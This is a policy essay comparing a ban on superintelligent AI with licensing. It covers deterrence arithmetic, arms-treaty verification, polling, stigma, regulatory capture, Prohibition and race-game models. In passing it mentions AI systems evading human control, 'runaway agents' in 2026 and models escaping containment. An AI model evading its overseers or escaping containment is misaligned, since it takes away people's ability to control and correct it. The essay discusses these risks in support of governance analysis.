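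Legislators could raise the maximum fine, but a company can't pay more than it has. Steven Shavell calls this *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). It is especially serious here because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss. Investors who expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might accept a one-in-two chance of losing a company worth $32 billion. If the project caused a catastrophe, there might also be nobody left to enforce the fine.

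Forfeiture helps deter violations by taking away the gain. A developer that loses its model on conviction keeps the gain, G, only if it escapes punishment, so the fine, F, has to satisfy p × F > (1 − p) × G, where p is the probability of punishment. The table shows the smallest fine that would deter a company from a violation worth $10 billion.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the company keeps the gain | Fine needed if it loses the gain |
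|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 25% | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 90% | $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

Forfeiture makes a great deal of difference when offenders nearly always get caught, but little when they rarely do. Even in the first case, the $1.1 billion in the last row is about twice the initial British fine that Anthropic would face on its 2025 revenue. The calculation also assumes that the court finds every copy of the model and acts before the company has earned anything from it.

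The threat of losing its license can deter a company that no realistic fine would. Suppose that Anthropic eventually made a profit of 20% on revenue of $68 billion, or $13.6 billion a year, and that it would lose its license for five years if it were punished for a violation. It would lose $68 billion in profit, so a 15% chance of punishment would be enough to outweigh a gain of $10 billion. Dissolution would cost the company at least as much. But a regulator can suspend a license within days, and can limit the suspension to one product or one month, whereas dissolving a company requires a court case and can't be done in part. The government will sometimes act this quickly. In June, a Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's models away from customers for more than two weeks. It is much less certain that the government would do the same for five years to a company that millions of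 people relied on.

Revoking licenses won't deter a company that never had one, or founders willing to lose their company to finish the project. Legislators need prison sentences to deter them. Employers can reimburse fines, but they can't protect their staff from prison. Since skilled engineers have plenty of other well-paid work, even a small risk of prison might leave an illegal project short of staff. The length of the sentence probably matters less than the chance of serving one. In a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime than that severity does. Funding inspectors may therefore deter more violations than raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to life.

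### What three arms treaties caught and missed

Governments have tried both strategies on weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program in the treaty's early years, and the program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the program was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992. The ban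 had made biological weapons disreputable, so the Soviet Union hid its program rather than ending it.

A treaty with inspectors has banned chemical weapons since 1997. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes that member states had declared. They did much less well with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but the inspectors' organization later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017. In September of that year, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

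The treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments seem to have feared the political cost of accusing someone and finding nothing. ControlAI's draft uses the same name for its inspections, but a British minister could order one without offending a foreign government, so officials would probably use the power more often.

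Nuclear technology comes closest to a licensing system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons may run civil reactors if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no material goes missing. Iraq accepted these terms, and inspectors regularly visited the declared parts of its research center at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been working on a bomb for years, partly in other buildings at the same site. Before the war, they had little power to look beyond what Iraq had declared. IAEA members responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives the agency access to more places, but only in countries that accept it.

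The system worked better in North Korea, at least at detecting violations. The country told inspectors in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but samples they took at the site indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, eventually left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Its declaration had given the inspectors a specific claim to disprove. A license would do the same for AI, because when a developer states how much compute it used to train a model, inspectors can check that figure against the chips.

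A large AI cluster, like a nuclear plant, is expensive, uses a lot of power and depends on equipment from a handful of suppliers. Research on better algorithms is more like biology, because a small group can do it in an ordinary building and an inspector would have trouble telling legal research from illegal. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the weak points in the treaty plan. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, detecting dangerous training will become more like detecting biological weapons, which is an argument for setting up inspections soon.

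Unlike all three weapons, an AI model is easy to copy. Inspectors who watch a tonne of sarin burn know that it is gone. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so inspectors could watch a company erase it without knowing that someone had kept a copy. Supervised destruction, which Sanders, Casar and ControlAI all want, would therefore work much better on computers than on models.

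In other ways AI should be easier to control. Scher notes that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies do most AI development. Courts can jail a chief executive but could do little to the Soviet Politburo, so the failures of these treaties are a better guide to an agreement between the United States and China than to a law inside either country. Scher also argues that a government has less to gain by cheating than it would with a bomb, because a superintelligence nobody could control would kill its owners along with everyone else, but this holds only if the government believes in that danger.

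### Moving abroad or going into hiding

A developer that cannot work legally in one country may move to another. ControlAI's draft covers a project if a substantial part of the technical or organizational work takes place in Britain, so a company could not avoid it by keeping its researchers in London and renting computers in Iowa. But the company could move its researchers abroad too, because the draft expressly exempts work carried out wholly outside Britain.

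Supporters of licensing can argue that it gives developers less reason to leave than a ban would, but some businesses leave to avoid a license too. When New York introduced a license for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, the exchange Kraken and several others stopped serving the state rather than apply. How many AI developers would do the same depends on how much the license costs them and how badly they need the customers.

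A ban or a licensing law can apply to foreign companies that sell to customers in the country. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the European Union, wherever they trained it. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange without an American headquarters, served Americans without complying with US rules, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. But a government has no such leverage over a developer that uses its model only internally, for example to trade shares or design the next model. That developer would still need thousands of chips, which governments can restrict, so the Sanders–Casar bill makes export controls part of its policy.

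Licensing would make a secret domestic project easier to hide but harder to recruit for. A licensed company already has the chips, the staff and a good reason for using a lot of electricity, so it could hide an illegal training run among its legal ones, as Iraq hid its nuclear weapons work beside reactors that inspectors were visiting. A total ban on large training runs would remove at least part of this cover, though data centers would still be running existing models. But a license gives cautious developers a legal way to do ambitious work, so those who go underground anyway will have fewer colleagues willing to join them.

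Those colleagues may be the best way to detect a violation. If each of 200 people on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. With 20 people, the chance would be only 18%. The actual chance depends on how people feel about the work and what happens to them if they talk. Soviet scientists living in a police state kept quiet for years, while employees of American AI companies have publicly endorsed a bill to ban what their employers are building.

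ControlAI's draft would encourage such reports with anonymous channels, immunity for those who act in good faith, and criminal penalties for employers who retaliate. It would also require the Home Secretary to set up a system for companies that break the law by accident. Such a system matters more under a ban, because a developer whose model has unexpectedly become much better at hacking has a strong reason to hide it if reporting it could lead to a life sentence. Since the 1970s, the United States has spared pilots most penalties for unintentional mistakes that they promptly report, and investigators have learned about many hazards that way. A license could include the same protection, and a regulator that already works with the company would probably hear about the problem sooner.

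All of this relies on having people in the project. As AI systems take over more of the research, a developer will need fewer staff to do the same work, leaving fewer people who might report the project. Inspectors would then have to depend more on records of chips, which is another reason to start keeping them while most chips are still easy to find.

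## Winning support and surviving changes of government

A legislature must vote to create the power to ban or license development, and a later legislature can take it away. In most polls a majority supports a ban or pause on superintelligence, but that majority disappears when pollsters offer mandatory safety standards as an alternative. Standards of the kind a license would enforce have broader support, and companies that meet them gain a reason to defend them, though they also have a reason to weaken them.

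### What people tell pollsters

When pollsters ask about a ban or pause by itself, around six in ten people approve. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 US adults favored a pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that 60% of 2,344 British adults favored banning "smarter-than-human" AI in a YouGov poll for ControlAI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered US voters opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, in a late September 2026 poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette.

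The Sanders–Casar bill had even more support, at 68% of US voters, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). But the article appeared on 10 September, almost two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so respondents could only have judged a description of it.

Support for stopping is much lower when people can choose a milder option. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a September poll that gave US adults four options for the pace of development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reached the same conclusion that month.

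The best poll for comparing the two strategies is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In June the institute asked 1,007 likely US voters, recruited from online panels, to choose between pairs of policies. Far more chose mandatory safety and security standards than a ban on systems more powerful than today's, even though the ban would last only until research proved such systems safe. Far more also chose that ban than no regulation.

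| Pollster | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, US, 2025 | Pause AI that outperforms humans, for or against | 67% for, 16% against |
| YouGov for ControlAI, UK, 2025 | Ban smarter-than-human AI | 60% for |
| Bryson Gillette, US, 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% against |
| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
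| Quinnipiac University, US, 2026 | Stop, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

Many people who choose a ban therefore seem to be rejecting the alternative they were offered. The institute found the same thing with local data centers: 57% wanted a ban when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative included safeguards. Opponents of all regulation may therefore help the ban if they block licensing and leave voters to choose between a ban and no regulation.

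However, the institute's wording also favored standards. The institute described them as including guardrails to stop AI from evading human control or being used to create biological weapons. Anyone who expected those guardrails to work would have little reason to want a ban. Nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence, and a question that mentioned this might have produced a closer result.

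In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which is close to a ban that lifts once they do. Since 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% gave both answers (82 + 66 − 100). Perhaps they dislike the word "ban" more than the policy. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the 82% is not reliable evidence of firm support for either strategy.

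Other surveys contain similar overlaps. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, yet 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* reports 71% support in Britain for a licensing regime and 73% for "halting the quick development of superintelligence," which could mean stopping development or only slowing it. Question order can also affect answers. In Demand Progress's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, the question on whether companies should have to prove their systems safe came just after one about AI developing weapons and blackmailing users.

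Mentioning China seems to change opinion less than politicians assume. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, found that slightly under half of US adults considered competing with China highly important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

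A policy that most people support in polls can still fail in Congress. In 2013 around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Few of the voters who supported the bill chose a senator on that issue, while many of those who opposed it did.

### Who supports what

On 16 September 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals asked the Senate to require independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. The signatories of their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They also included the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty. Some of the strongest supporters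 of a ban will therefore accept binding standards as a minimum.

Supporters of standards are less willing to accept a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter but wanted "a more measured approach" than the Sanders–Casar bill. Roll Call reported that its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had already urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal on AI, so he was not objecting to restraint in general. A licensing bill has a considerable advantage because it can draw support from both groups.

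The ban is also associated with the Democratic Party. Progressives see it as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates, according to Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. A Democratic president might sign it, but a law that one party passes alone is an obvious target when the other party returns to power. Voters are much less divided by party over formal review of models before release, which 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported in the AI Policy Institute survey.

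Trump treats AI as a race with China, and in September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it. The race argument counts against licensing nearly as much as against a ban, because any restraint looks like a handicap in a race. The argument may not outlast his presidency, since Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of how he has handled AI.

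In Britain the ban has more establishment support. The parliamentarians who wrote to Andy Burnham on 11 September included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, Stan reported. Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith signed. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

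In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel presents the ban as a national security measure, arguing that no country could use a superintelligence as a weapon because nobody would control it. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, similarly argues that no government has an interest in anyone building one. This argument may persuade people who distrust regulation but worry about foreign threats. But Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI, compared with just over 70 who signed the letter for a ban. Campaigners collected the names separately, so the gap is only a rough guide to relative support, but it fits the American polls.

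The British government rejected the ban before Sobel had formally presented it but left open narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacked the necessary energy and data centers, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

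John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan had overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime, and it can avoid the problem by buying the rights. Britain could also end this accidental ban by building data centers or relaxing copyright law, even if Parliament never discussed superintelligence.

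### Whether stigma could make a ban last

Supporters of a ban hope people will come to see building superintelligence as shameful, so that the ban would survive a government that disliked it. The best-known studies of how such a stigma develops are about weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that moral revulsion has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons since 1945. Campaigners and governments without the bomb persuaded people that it was unlike other weapons. Leaders then had to justify even considering its use, and eventually most of them stopped considering it.

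Some of her evidence comes from leaders who resented the taboo. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that it restrained them. The United States later lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons, although North Vietnam had none.

Critics reply that American leaders also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. China or the Soviet Union might have retaliated, and scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage. The public's revulsion at using them may also be fairly weak. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

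Chemical weapons are a closer parallel because governments banned gas shells before armies had used them. At The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, refused, partly because nobody had yet developed such a shell or shown that it would be crueler than other weapons. In 1915, German troops released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders rather than shells, so Germany could claim that it had kept to the wording of the agreement.

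Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the early ban mattered anyway because it marked gas as different from other new weapons, so people treated its use as a violation rather than as normal progress in warfare. Governments banned its use again in 1925, and armies in Europe largely refrained from using it on the battlefield in the Second World War. But by then gas had killed around 90,000 people in the First World War, and masks had made it less effective, so generals were giving up a weapon that was horrifying and not especially useful.

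Superintelligence has caused no such horror, and its developers expect it to be extremely useful. The Hague agreement is some evidence that a stigma can start before a disaster, but the agreement did not prevent the first disaster. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a stigma that formed only afterwards would come too late. The runaway agents of 2026 may have given people an early warning, since 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University they were concerned about future AI threatening human survival.

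A stigma could still develop against the most dangerous form of AI even though more than a billion people already use AI. People accept chlorine as a disinfectant in drinking water but abhor it as a weapon. Using AI also doesn't seem to make people trust it. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but trust in it remained low.

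Superintelligence would be harder to stigmatize than chemical weapons. Gassing soldiers with chlorine is a different activity from disinfecting water with it, but a superintelligence might just be the next version of a familiar product, and users would see another improvement much like the ones they had already welcomed. Loss of human control would probably be a better target for stigma than a level of intelligence, because people can more easily picture an AI system escaping from a company than one that exceeds them at most cognitive tasks.

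The word "superintelligence" is becoming less useful to campaigners. Roll Call reported that Trump said in September he would use it for AI in general, because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He then ordered federal agencies to use the new name. A ban on superintelligence will be harder to explain to people who think the word means chatbots.

A ban could benefit from stigma among a small group, even if most users' feelings didn't change. Tannenwald's evidence is largely about presidents and their advisers, and few engineers have the skills to build a superintelligence. If enough of them refused, a project would have trouble finding staff. But engineers who think superintelligence would cure diseases may be proud to work on it, and a criminal law may not change their minds.

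### Regulatory capture and its uses

The main objection to licensing is that the companies will end up controlling the regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. A favorable rule is worth a lot to each established company and costs each member of the public only a little, so the companies work harder to get it than the public does to stop it. They also know more about their products than the regulator does and can offer its staff better-paid jobs.

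Critics suspected Sam Altman of seeking regulatory capture when he asked for licensing in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Axios reported that he made the same charge in November 2026 against legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The concern is reasonable, since a license costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $68 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as long as the exemption does not cover dangerous models. Sacks's theory doesn't easily explain why Altman lost interest in licensing as OpenAI grew, since a larger company should have gained more from keeping rivals out.

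Another danger is that companies will ask for a regulator too weak to stop them, as a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers suggests. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

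The draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. States could not make up for this, because the bill would override their laws on frontier AI.

A company trying to exclude its rivals would want strict standards that only it could meet, and this draft has almost none. The draft would mainly protect Anthropic from the government. The Commerce Department's unexplained order in June gave the company some reason to want that protection, and small developers would benefit from it too. But Congress could protect them all by requiring written reasons and a quick appeal, without making it so hard to stop a dangerous model. Hashim did find some improvements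 on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the language on state laws.

A ban can also favor established companies. If it let them keep selling their existing models while nobody could train a better one, it would protect them from new competitors.

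Supporters of licensing can reply that a company's self-interest sometimes protects a rule. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that reforms last when companies and other groups reorganize around them. In 2018, when the first Trump administration was reconsidering limits on mercury from power stations, electricity companies asked it to keep them because the industry had already spent more than $18 billion to comply. The administration later withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but kept the limits. AI companies that had paid for tests and inspectors might similarly oppose a president who wanted to let untested rivals into the market.

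No company would make money by obeying a ban on superintelligence, so fewer companies would defend one. Workers might defend it instead. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 8 in 10 US adults think the government should prioritize protecting workers. But a narrow ban would leave companies free to replace workers with ordinary AI, so unions might not think it worth much effort.

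Licensing is more exposed to a hostile president in one respect, because the regulator needs money, staff and competent leadership every year. A president could leave the law alone and appoint someone who would approve every application. A ban needs less administration, although a president could tell prosecutors to ignore it. State laws give both strategies some protection, because state officials can keep enforcing them after a change of president. That is a good reason for Congress to let states pass stricter laws, as the September letter requests. In the AI Policy Institute survey, only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI.

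### What happened to alcohol prohibition

The United States once banned a popular product nationally and then replaced the ban with licensing. The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, forbade making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks. All but two of the 48 states eventually ratified it. The ban lasted less than 14 years, even though it was as well protected from a change of government as an American law can be, because repeal required another amendment, with two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states in favor.

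Prohibition's strict definition of alcoholic drinks was part of the problem. Many supporters had expected beer and wine to remain legal, but Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In a 1922 postal poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*, about 39% of respondents wanted strict enforcement, 41% wanted to allow light wine and beer, and 21% wanted repeal. The poll was unscientific, but it suggests that a milder law might have kept majority support. Congress did not legalize weak beer until 1933. By then the Depression had made alcohol taxes attractive, and years of gang violence and corruption had turned many people against the whole policy.

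Prohibition lost its support even though it reduced drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70%. People could see the problems the ban caused in their own towns, but the illnesses it prevented were much less visible. A ban on superintelligence would have the same difficulty, because people wouldn't see any catastrophe it prevented.

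After Prohibition ended, some states ran their own liquor stores and others licensed private sellers. These systems have changed a great deal but have lasted more than 90 years, partly because the businesses that profit from them defend them. Those businesses have also used the systems to keep out competitors. Michigan and New York let local wineries ship wine directly to customers while restricting direct shipments from wineries in other states, until the Supreme Court struck down both laws in *Granholm v. Heald* (2005).

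A ban on superintelligence should be easier to keep than Prohibition was. Nobody would have to give up something they already use, as millions of American drinkers did, and training a leading model still takes thousands of chips, while people could make alcohol in a kitchen. But the ban would have to work much better than Prohibition, because stopping only a third of superintelligence projects might do almost no good, whereas cutting drinking by a third does some.

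The Sanders–Casar ban on precursors much more closely resembles Prohibition. If courts applied that ban to models already on sale, millions of people would lose products they use every day. Congress would also have repeated its 1919 mistake of forbidding far more than many of the law's supporters had expected.

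## Holding under competitive pressure

A law can weaken even while it keeps its support at home, because rivals gain by ignoring it. A rival may be a company that wants easier treatment or a country that never accepted the law. Developers who obey see others getting ahead and ask for exceptions.

### How each rule gives way

Licensing standards usually erode gradually. Suppose an applicant tells the regulator that a competitor will release a similar model next month, and that one of the required tests takes six weeks. Waiving the test seems harmless, since the competitor will soon expose the public to the same danger. The next applicant then cites that waiver and asks for the same one. If the regulator accepted evidence 5% weaker at each of twelve approvals, its final standard would be only 54% of the original (0.95^12), though no single decision would have looked like a change of policy.

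Approvals can also get faster while the written standard stays the same. Government testers will probably find fewer problems in 30 days of early access to a new model than in the 90 days the White House first planned.

A ban leaves no license terms to negotiate, so companies that want to weaken it have to try to narrow its definition, block its enforcement or get it repealed. A government could decide, for example, that a model "greatly" accelerates AI research only if it doubles the speed, which would make many systems legal without a vote. It could also keep the law but not enforce it. In 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, then kept extending the delay until new investors took over the American business a year later. About 170 million Americans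 used the app, so enforcement would have been unpopular.

The last possibility is a sudden exit, in which a legislature repeals a ban or a country leaves a treaty. An exit is much easier to notice than a waiver, so other governments have a chance to respond, but it removes the whole restraint at once.

### Bright lines and flexible rules

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for limits without exceptions. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a plan. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, which people settle on without discussion because each expects the other to. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that enemies in wartime find limits similarly. Both sides can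 recognize "no gas," whereas "some gas" leaves them to work out how much, where and against whom, and an army that uses slightly more than it did last month can tell itself that nothing has changed.

This favors a ban on superintelligence over a license, because zero is easier to recognize than any tolerated amount of risk. But the argument works only if everyone can tell where the line is, and people may not agree on whether a model slightly better than the last one is a superintelligence. A limit of 10^25 operations is measurable but arbitrary, so a developer who wants to use 2 × 10^25 will ask what is special about the lower number. A halt to any training run larger than the largest so far might be a better focal point, although companies would first have to disclose the size of their past runs.

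Opponents of rigid rules reply that countries under pressure will abandon them, when they could have adapted flexible ones. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a good test because it allows no reservations, so a member can't keep mines for even one dangerous border. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they were leaving. Finland's parliament approved the decision by 157 votes to 18, and the last of the five withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so.

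Campaigners had worked for years to stigmatize both weapons, and Finland had destroyed about a million mines. The stigma did not hold among governments that feared being invaded next. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension and doesn't let a country at war leave until the war ends.

Still, around 160 countries stayed in the mine treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. Its foreign minister warned that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines. Russia had never joined either treaty, so the countries that left gave up a restraint their main enemy had never shared. If the United States banned superintelligence and China did not, the United States would also be under a restraint that its main rival did not share.

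An older agreement, amended in 1996, regulates mines instead of banning them, for example by requiring armies to record where they lay them. Russia, China and the United States belong to it, as do the five countries that left the ban. A flexible rule can survive partly because it requires less of its members. This agreement kept its members, but it did not stop Russian forces from mining a large part of Ukraine.

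### A race between two rivals

A simple game can show when two rivals would keep an agreement that nobody can enforce. Suppose two developers, or two countries, decide in each round whether to hold back or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one races secretly while the other holds back, the one that races gets 5. These numbers are illustrative, but they reflect the problem that cheating brings the largest short-term gain, while both sides do worse in an open race than if both hold back.

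Suppose also that each player holds back until it discovers the other has cheated, and then races forever. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A player with a d of 0.9 cares nearly as much about the next round as about this one.

Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

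3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5.

If the cheating goes undetected for three rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each before the open race begins, for a total of 5 + 5d + 5d² + d³/(1 − d). The same steps give 3 ≥ 5 − 4d³, so d³ must be at least 0.5 and d at least 0.79.

In general, if a cheater has k rounds before the other player responds, d^k must be at least 0.5, meaning that a payoff k rounds away must be worth at least half as much as one today. If the payoff for being the only cheater is 21 instead of 5, d^k must be at least 0.9, as the table also shows.

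| Rounds of cheating before the rival responds | Lowest discount factor if cheating pays 5 | If cheating pays 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The discount factor depends on how likely the agreement is to remain relevant, as well as on patience. Suppose a company has a d of 0.95 but sees a 30% chance each round that an outsider will win the race and make the agreement irrelevant. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. At the original payoffs, it would keep the agreement if its rival could detect cheating after one round, but not if detection took three.

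Fast detection also allows milder punishment. With a d of 0.9, two rounds of open racing are enough to deter a cheater whose rival notices after one round, but it takes five if the rival notices after three. Milder punishment matters because inspectors make mistakes. If each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm and every alarm starts a permanent race, the agreement has a 64% chance of collapsing within 20 rounds even if nobody cheats. The best argument for a flexible rule is that a regulator that can suspend a license for a month can respond to a doubtful alarm without ending the whole agreement.

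Whether a ban or a license exposes violations sooner depends on who is watching. Within one country, a license probably does, because a regulator with a company's records, or inspectors on site, could notice within days that a training run had exceeded its permit. A foreign government has much less information. If all large runs were banned, it would only have to find one, without working out whether the other country's officials had properly licensed it. Under licensing, it might learn that a rival's regulator had waived a test and not know whether to treat that as cheating.

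Better inspection can't save the agreement if cheating wins the race outright. A developer that could finish a superintelligence before anyone noticed, and then control it, would get 5 in every round, which beats 3 a round at any discount factor. So a treaty has to detect a project early enough to stop it, rather than rely on punishment afterwards. The calculation changes if the developer expects to lose control of what it builds, because cheating would then destroy its own future too.

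### Why a race reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ask how much safety developers would choose if the first to build a powerful AI won everything. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a team hates to lose. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everyone gets 0.

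Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, its chance of avoiding disaster, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than s − L, for an expected payoff of about s − L. Accepting defeat gives it s × (1 − e), where e is the share of the payoff it loses if the leader wins safely. It accepts defeat only if s × e is no more than L, so the leader can't choose more than L/e without giving the other team a reason to cut safety and win. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the leader chooses 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, because the teams trust each other more or will share the benefits, the leader can choose 0.5.

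Extra teams make this worse because they narrow the average lead. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. When e is 1, going from two teams to five therefore raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. A license that keeps small competitors out, which critics usually count as a fault, may therefore make the race less dangerous. A regulator could help more directly by setting a minimum level of safety, so that no licensed team could win by going below it.

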